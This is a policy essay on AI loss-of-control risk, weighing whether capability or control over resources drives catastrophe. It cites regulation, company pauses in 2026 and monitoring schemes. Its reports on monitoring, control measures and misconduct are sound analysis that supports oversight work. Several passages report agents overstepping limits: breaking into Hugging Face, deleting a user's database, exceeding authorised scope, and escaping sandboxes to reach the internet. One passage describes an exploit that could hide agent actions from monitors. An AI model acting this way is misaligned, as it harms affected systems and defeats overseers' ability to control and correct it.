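Anthropic's figures for early 2026 cover a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its business customers. A tool call is a single use of an outside tool, such as running a program or sending a message. In 73% of the calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way, and only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half were for software engineering. The share of calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

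These figures are limited because Claude made the classifications, Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers had built, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. Even a small percentage can include a serious case, since one irreversible action might matter more than a million reversible ones. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. This suggests people are giving the agent more valuable work, though not necessarily access to more dangerous things.

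### Customers who can leave and people who can't

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to limit careless delegation, because companies with unreliable systems lose customers, as Cruise did to Waymo. This is a serious reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because competition will favour companies that keep oversight if it prevents expensive failures. For example, an airline that removed its pilots to save money would soon go out of business after its first crash.

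The reply works best when customers can see a failure and blame the right company for it. A car hitting a pedestrian is an obvious failure, but it is much harder to notice that an investment adviser has gradually steered its clients towards whatever improves its own ratings. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would easily satisfy customers for years, because they would be reliable for as long as reliability brought them more influence. Customers also have little reason to leave when the harm falls on someone else.

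As a government program, Australia's Robodebt scheme had no customers to lose. From 2015 to 2019, it used a simple calculation to find welfare recipients who might have underreported their earnings. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the rest of it. The calculation assigned them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it looked as though they had failed to report A$13,000.

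People then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. It also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

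The calculation used average income to estimate what people earned each fortnight, which worked for anyone with a steady wage. It had almost no capability by any definition. The government gave it great authority because it was cheap and promised large savings, not because it performed well. In such cases control over resources barely depends on capability (dR/dC is close to zero). A more competent system might have done less harm, for instance by recognising that many people on benefits work for only part of the year.

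Robodebt also complicates the argument that simple systems are easy to correct. The program couldn't resist correction, but the government defended it for about four years. Before it began, officials had advice that income averaging might be unlawful, so they are partly to blame, not just the proxy. But the government could refund most of the money, and the scheme doesn't clearly meet even the SB 53 threshold. Robodebt is weak evidence that people would give crude systems the means to kill thousands, though it is good evidence that they give such systems authority over hundreds of thousands of lives.

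### What "mainly" can mean

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, attribute the danger to the combination of superhuman abilities and agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They suggest that developers could make such systems safer by restricting their knowledge to one field, narrowing the range of actions they can take, or preventing them from planning far ahead.

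Bengio and colleagues propose an intelligent system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. It could also check actions proposed by other AI systems and block the dangerous ones. Nobody has yet shown that a very capable system of this kind would remain free of goals, and Bengio and colleagues devote much of their plan to preventing goals from emerging.

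If losing control to an AI agent requires intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goals, then removing any one of them should prevent most such losses. An agent without affordances can't do anything with its intelligence directly, like an AI scientist whose text nobody acts on. An agent with little intelligence can't evade the people trying to stop it, and one without goals has no reason to evade them.

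But this holds only for losing control to an agent. A crude rule that controls something dangerous enough, like the launch program, could meet the SB 53 threshold and even cause the thousands of deaths described in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The case that both capability and control over resources are necessary is much stronger for permanent loss of control, because that usually requires something that keeps people from recovering.

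When every factor is necessary, it makes no sense to ask how much of the risk each one contributes on its own, just as nobody can say whether a rectangle's area comes mainly from its length or its width. But we can ask why one rectangle is larger than another. Scharre's four weapons differ in possible damage because of their reach and who approves each strike. Among the networks of different sizes that Pan and colleagues trained, the difference comes from capability. Each comparison makes one factor look like the main one because the other doesn't vary.

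Growth in harm over time can also be divided between the two factors. Suppose that harm equals capability times resource control, and that in one year capability triples and resource control grows by half. Harm then grows 4.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of multiplied factors add up, capability accounts for 73% of the growth. However, there is no agreed scale for measuring whether capability has tripled.

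It also doesn't account for why resource control grew. If people delegated more only because the systems had improved, a defender of the capability view could attribute the entire increase to capability. A defender of the resource view could answer that people might have kept the better systems without giving them the extra access. The two could agree on the figures and the causes but disagree about which of those causes people could have changed.

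When a harm requires two conditions, people usually blame the one that isn't always present. A house fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but investigators usually blame the spark because oxygen is always there. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, they would blame the leak. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising whatever anyone does, so they treat it as a given and concentrate on access. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force people to hand over access once capable systems exist, so access would become widespread too. They expect a company that withholds it to mostly lose business to one that doesn't.

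## What each view puts first in the next few years

The capability view and the resource view differ on which causes of a catastrophe people can remove and which they should remove first, largely because they differ on which safeguards will still work in a few years.

On the capability view, limiting a system's access to resources delays the danger at most. A capable enough system will get around the limit, or people will lift it because the system has become too useful to hold back. The best time to act is therefore before anyone builds such a system. Developers would decide in advance which abilities are dangerous, test for them, and, if a model has them, stop until they know how to give it the right goals. The view's first priority is alignment research, the work of making systems pursue what people intend. Slower development gives that research time to catch up.

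Testing a model only before release would be too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated, and the traffic-control networks that Pan and colleagues trained went wrong suddenly as they grew. A developer who took both seriously would test a model several times during training and restrict what it could reach during the tests.

Thresholds also need a reliable measure. If a law had required developers to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, it would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method of counting cheating but banned it under the other two.

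The resource view starts from the things that could be damaged. An electricity regulator who held this view would list every program able to open a circuit breaker, whether a new language model or a control program from the 1980s. The regulator could then cap the number of towns that any one program controls, install automatic cut-outs, and make sure engineers can still run the grid by hand, all without measuring how intelligent the programs are. The cap reduces the harm a failure does each minute, the cut-outs shorten the failure, and manual operation reduces the harm that continues afterwards.

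Legislators also have to consider malfunctions and misuse. Limiting the resources AI systems control helps with malfunctions, and limiting their capability helps with misuse. These are good reasons for either kind of law, but they don't show which view is right about the risk from AI systems with wrong goals.

The order also depends on how long each measure takes. A company can cut off an agent's internet access in an afternoon, but alignment research takes much longer, so even someone who thinks access matters more today has a reason to fund the research now. But cutting off access is easy only while people can manage without the system. Once AI systems do most of the work, as in Christiano's comparison with 100 billion employees, it may be too late to restrict them.

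### Laws about models and laws about uses

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains both approaches. One part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk. The threshold is the same whether customers use the model to draft text or to run a port.

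Another part of the Act lists some uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety controls of electricity and water supplies. Systems for these purposes must keep records and allow people to oversee them, however small the underlying model is.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start the same month, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A few outright bans on particular uses already applied, but the EU's other rules about dangerous uses will start at least 16 months after its rules about models became enforceable. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so this order doesn't show that the EU favors the capability view.

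The part of the Act about uses also has gaps where simple systems could do the most harm. The Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes, so it would not cover the launch program. Its drafters also meant to leave out programs that only follow rules written by people. A European Robodebt would be a listed use, because the list includes reclaiming public benefits, but its calculation might be too simple to legally count as AI. On the resource view, simplicity is a poor reason to exempt it.

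The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models, is less one-sided than a compute threshold because it lists capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances as sources of systemic risk. A developer who follows it must therefore consider which tools a model can use as well as how capable it is. But the developer may not know what its customers later connect the model to.

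The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this would include the incident in which a coding agent deleted a user's database. Stix and colleagues argue that the Code's drafters can't have meant anything so small, because a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market.

SB 53 also starts from training computation, but it counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on both subjects. Incident reports are useful on either view, since they can show what a model tried to do and what it could reach. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system operating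 beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which several agents did in 2026.

Companies' frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The definition describes capability in the strict sense, because Astra would meet it even if nobody gave it the tools.

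Some thresholds are harder to classify. Stix and colleagues compare two that were meant to detect AI systems speeding up AI research. Anthropic's required that a model be able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's required that people had already used a system to accelerate AI development substantially. A highly capable model that nobody had used could meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, so Google DeepMind's partly measures delegation. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further, with a threshold for moderately capable systems that have extensive access.

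### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues recommend that governments and companies start by managing a system's deployment context (where people use it and what they use it for), its affordances and its permissions.

Their proposal looks like the resource view, but they make it for a different reason. They say a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they set it aside because researchers understand those factors too poorly. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system would need to copy itself to escape control. They also don't know at what level an ability becomes dangerous, or how to account for several moderate abilities that are dangerous in combination. An official can check whether a system has an email account without answering these questions.

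The first step is to decide whether a deployment context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues apply the label where a failure would probably do severe harm, and where complexity and lack of time make the failure likely to spread before anyone can respond. They suggest critical infrastructure, military use and AI research as examples. They include AI research partly because of concerns that AI systems improving other AI systems could cause very rapid growth in capability.

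An operator would then check whether the task requires each of the system's affordances and what else each one would make possible. An email account, for example, lets a system write to strangers. The ability to create cloud accounts and manage passwords is more serious, because a system could use it to give itself more computers or wider privileges. If the task does require an affordance, the operator can still narrow its permissions. The operator would repeat the review at fixed intervals and whenever the risks changed.

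This is sensible advice, but parts of it are hard to follow without knowing how capable the system is. What someone could do with permission to read a calendar is fairly easy to list. But coding agents often need permission to run any code on a computer, and what someone could do with that depends on how skilled they are at writing code.

Stix and colleagues expect their scheme to weaken over time. Limits make systems less useful, so competition will push companies and armies to loosen them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody foresaw. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

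The phrase "could obtain" brings the definition closer to the capability view. A system locked in a laboratory would count if it could get out and gain what it needed. Stix and colleagues compare the situation to sitting on a powder keg that either a misaligned goal or a pure malfunction could set off. Malfunctions would remain possible even if alignment were completely solved, so they think a society in this state is highly unlikely to avoid loss of control forever.

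That conclusion needs numbers, which they don't provide. If the chance of disaster were 1% every year, the total chance would be about 39% over fifty years and would approach certainty in the long run. But if better safeguards halved the yearly chance each year, starting from the same 1%, the total would never exceed about 2%. Disaster can therefore remain possible every year without being inevitable. The long-run risk depends on whether safeguards improve faster than new systems and new permissions create risk.

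Stix and colleagues recommend staying out of the vulnerable state if possible, and otherwise preventing a disaster indefinitely through testing, monitoring, control measures and emergency plans. They also describe each change in a system or its setting as a new roll of the dice. An operator who believed this would change a system's permissions less often, however many it had.

### The case for resilience

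Restricting access to AI models does little to protect against a system that someone else has deployed carelessly. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society should therefore invest more in resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which would restrict AI models to keep dangerous abilities out of most people's hands.

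Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. The basic techniques are also well known. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would need ever stronger powers, perhaps including licences for each release and restrictions on open models. A breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat the policy, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared.

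They don't oppose every restriction. Voluntary tests before release, for instance, might give defenders a few months to prepare. They set a higher standard of justification for "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to act on anticipated harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who often had better access to the software. The tools were not banned, and the internet became safer through better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. They admit that the transition was painful and that, for a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. This time, they expect schools, hospitals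 and power grids to be at real risk unless governments help them.

All of this concerns misuse and needs some adjustment to apply to AI systems with misspecified goals, but the defences mostly work against both. Fixing a security flaw keeps out an AI agent as well as a criminal, and a supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous order regardless of who or what placed it.

The argument against burdening AI companies applies less well when a developer's own agents break into another company during a test. The developer is then much more directly responsible than when a criminal misuses its model, since in that case the criminal is arguably responsible and the developer isn't. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, rules for such tests would be less extraordinary than limits on what the company may sell. The rules would also address a kind of harm that has already occurred.

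Defenders of the capability view also reply that a flood barrier works partly because water doesn't search for the weakest section, whereas a capable agent might. After the September incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. If systems can widen their own access this way, a hospital can't base its defences on what its own software is supposed to reach.

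The same exercise also supports resilience, because OpenAI repaired the flaws and warned the software's maintainers. One flaw was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had fixed the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they didn't release a new version then, so people kept using the flawed one for months.

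Delays like this are the main practical weakness of resilience, which requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software maintainers to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at coordinating such work, but they would rather fix the ordinary process of government than bypass it. That may be right in the long run, though on the capability view there may not be time. The time available depends on whether better models help attackers or defenders more, and the OpenAI exercise shows only that they can help both.

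### What companies changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026. Some of these steps limited what models could access, and others delayed more capable models.

| When | Step | What it mainly limited |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused frontier model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Resource control |
| August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Growth in capability |
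| August | Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Both |
| September | OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools | Resource control, with slower growth in capability as a result |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Use of a model that behaved badly |
| October | OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked | Resource control |
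| November | Anthropic announced a delay to the first stage of training its next model | Growth in capability |

Anthropic's August step is hard to place under either view. A model practises tasks in a training environment, often with tools, so closing one removes access and also stops the model from learning there.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit either heading, because it concerned the model's propensity to exceed its authorised scope. An equally capable model with the same access might have been acceptable if it had stayed within that scope. The decision did not stop later releases, and by November the developer documentation around OpenAI's *Changelog* included a guide to using GPT-6.2.

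OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how a company can combine the two views. OpenAI uses a model's capability to decide whether it needs extra safeguards. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. The safeguards mostly limit access, for example through stronger sandboxes and networks in which one breach doesn't open a route to the internet.

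The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Knight Capital's failure was over in less than an hour, so an hour would be far too long for an agent with that kind of access. It is more reasonable for an agent in a sandbox, provided the agent can't escape it.

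OpenAI's September suspension lasted 11 days. According to the company's account in The Tribune, it restarted training after testing and repairing its defences and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, so in practice it treated the incident largely as a problem of access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, likewise puts sandbox containment first for models still in research, and alignment tests at the stage when staff begin to use them.

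The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit in these defences that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside groups to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

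By the end of November, both companies were also proposing limits on capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they evidently think the limit is some way off.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on the same day that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing models to projects that include alignment. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called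 six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A newsletter article, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. The author accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would have legal consequences. But an inspector would still find it much harder to establish when a company would otherwise have started training than to compare an agent's permissions with a written policy.

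Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The rule restricts how a model is used in order to slow the growth of capability, so people on either side of the dispute could support it. It would be difficult to enforce because the same experiment can often serve both safety and capability research.

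### Acting while the disagreement lasts

Researchers disagreed about the most likely route to catastrophe well before these incidents. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how probable various explanations were. These included a takeover by a superintelligent system, war, misuse and each part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The main findings, published in 2021, were that researchers disagreed considerably and that most were very unsure of their own answers.

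The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Its options also don't fit neatly into the two views, because Christiano's scenarios involve capable systems to which people have handed a great deal of control. A larger 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which 2,778 AI researchers answered, has a similar limitation. One scenario it asked about was a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals, and a system could be powerful because of its abilities or because of what it controls.

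Someone who is unsure which view is right can begin with measures that both support. For measures that only one view supports, the harm from a mistake matters as much as its likelihood. If the resource view is wrong, its measures may give people false confidence in limits that a capable system can evade. If the capability view is wrong, slower development will have delayed useful medicines and software while crude programs stayed in charge of dangerous equipment.

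The judgments in the table follow from each view's premises. For measures that both views support, the last column gives the downside if the danger is smaller than either view implies.

| Measure | Supported by | Cost if the view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents only the tools and permissions they need | Both | Agents do less useful work, and people spend time on requests for access |
| Monitor agents and be ready to stop them | Both | Computing power, and interruptions from false alarms |
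| Report incidents and let outsiders inspect safeguards | Both | Staff time, and some risk of leaking secrets |
| Keep nuclear launch decisions with people | Both | Possibly a slower response to a real attack |
| Restrict the use of new models in AI research | Both | Slower research, including some that would have improved safety |
| Fund alignment research | Mainly the capability view | Money and skilled people that could have gone to protecting infrastructure |
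| Set capability thresholds and test during training | Mainly the capability view | Useful models arrive later, and simple systems in dangerous roles escape attention |
| Slow development or cap capability | The capability view | Delayed benefits, and a possible advantage for less careful competitors |
| Regulate dangerous uses, including by simple programs | Mainly the resource view | Paperwork for harmless tools, and little protection from a system that can leave its assigned role |
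| Cap how much any one system controls | Mainly the resource view | Less efficient services, and false confidence if systems can combine or acquire access |
| Pay for manual fallbacks, spare capacity and reversible designs | Mainly the resource view | Expensive equipment that may sit idle, or that a capable system could disable as well |
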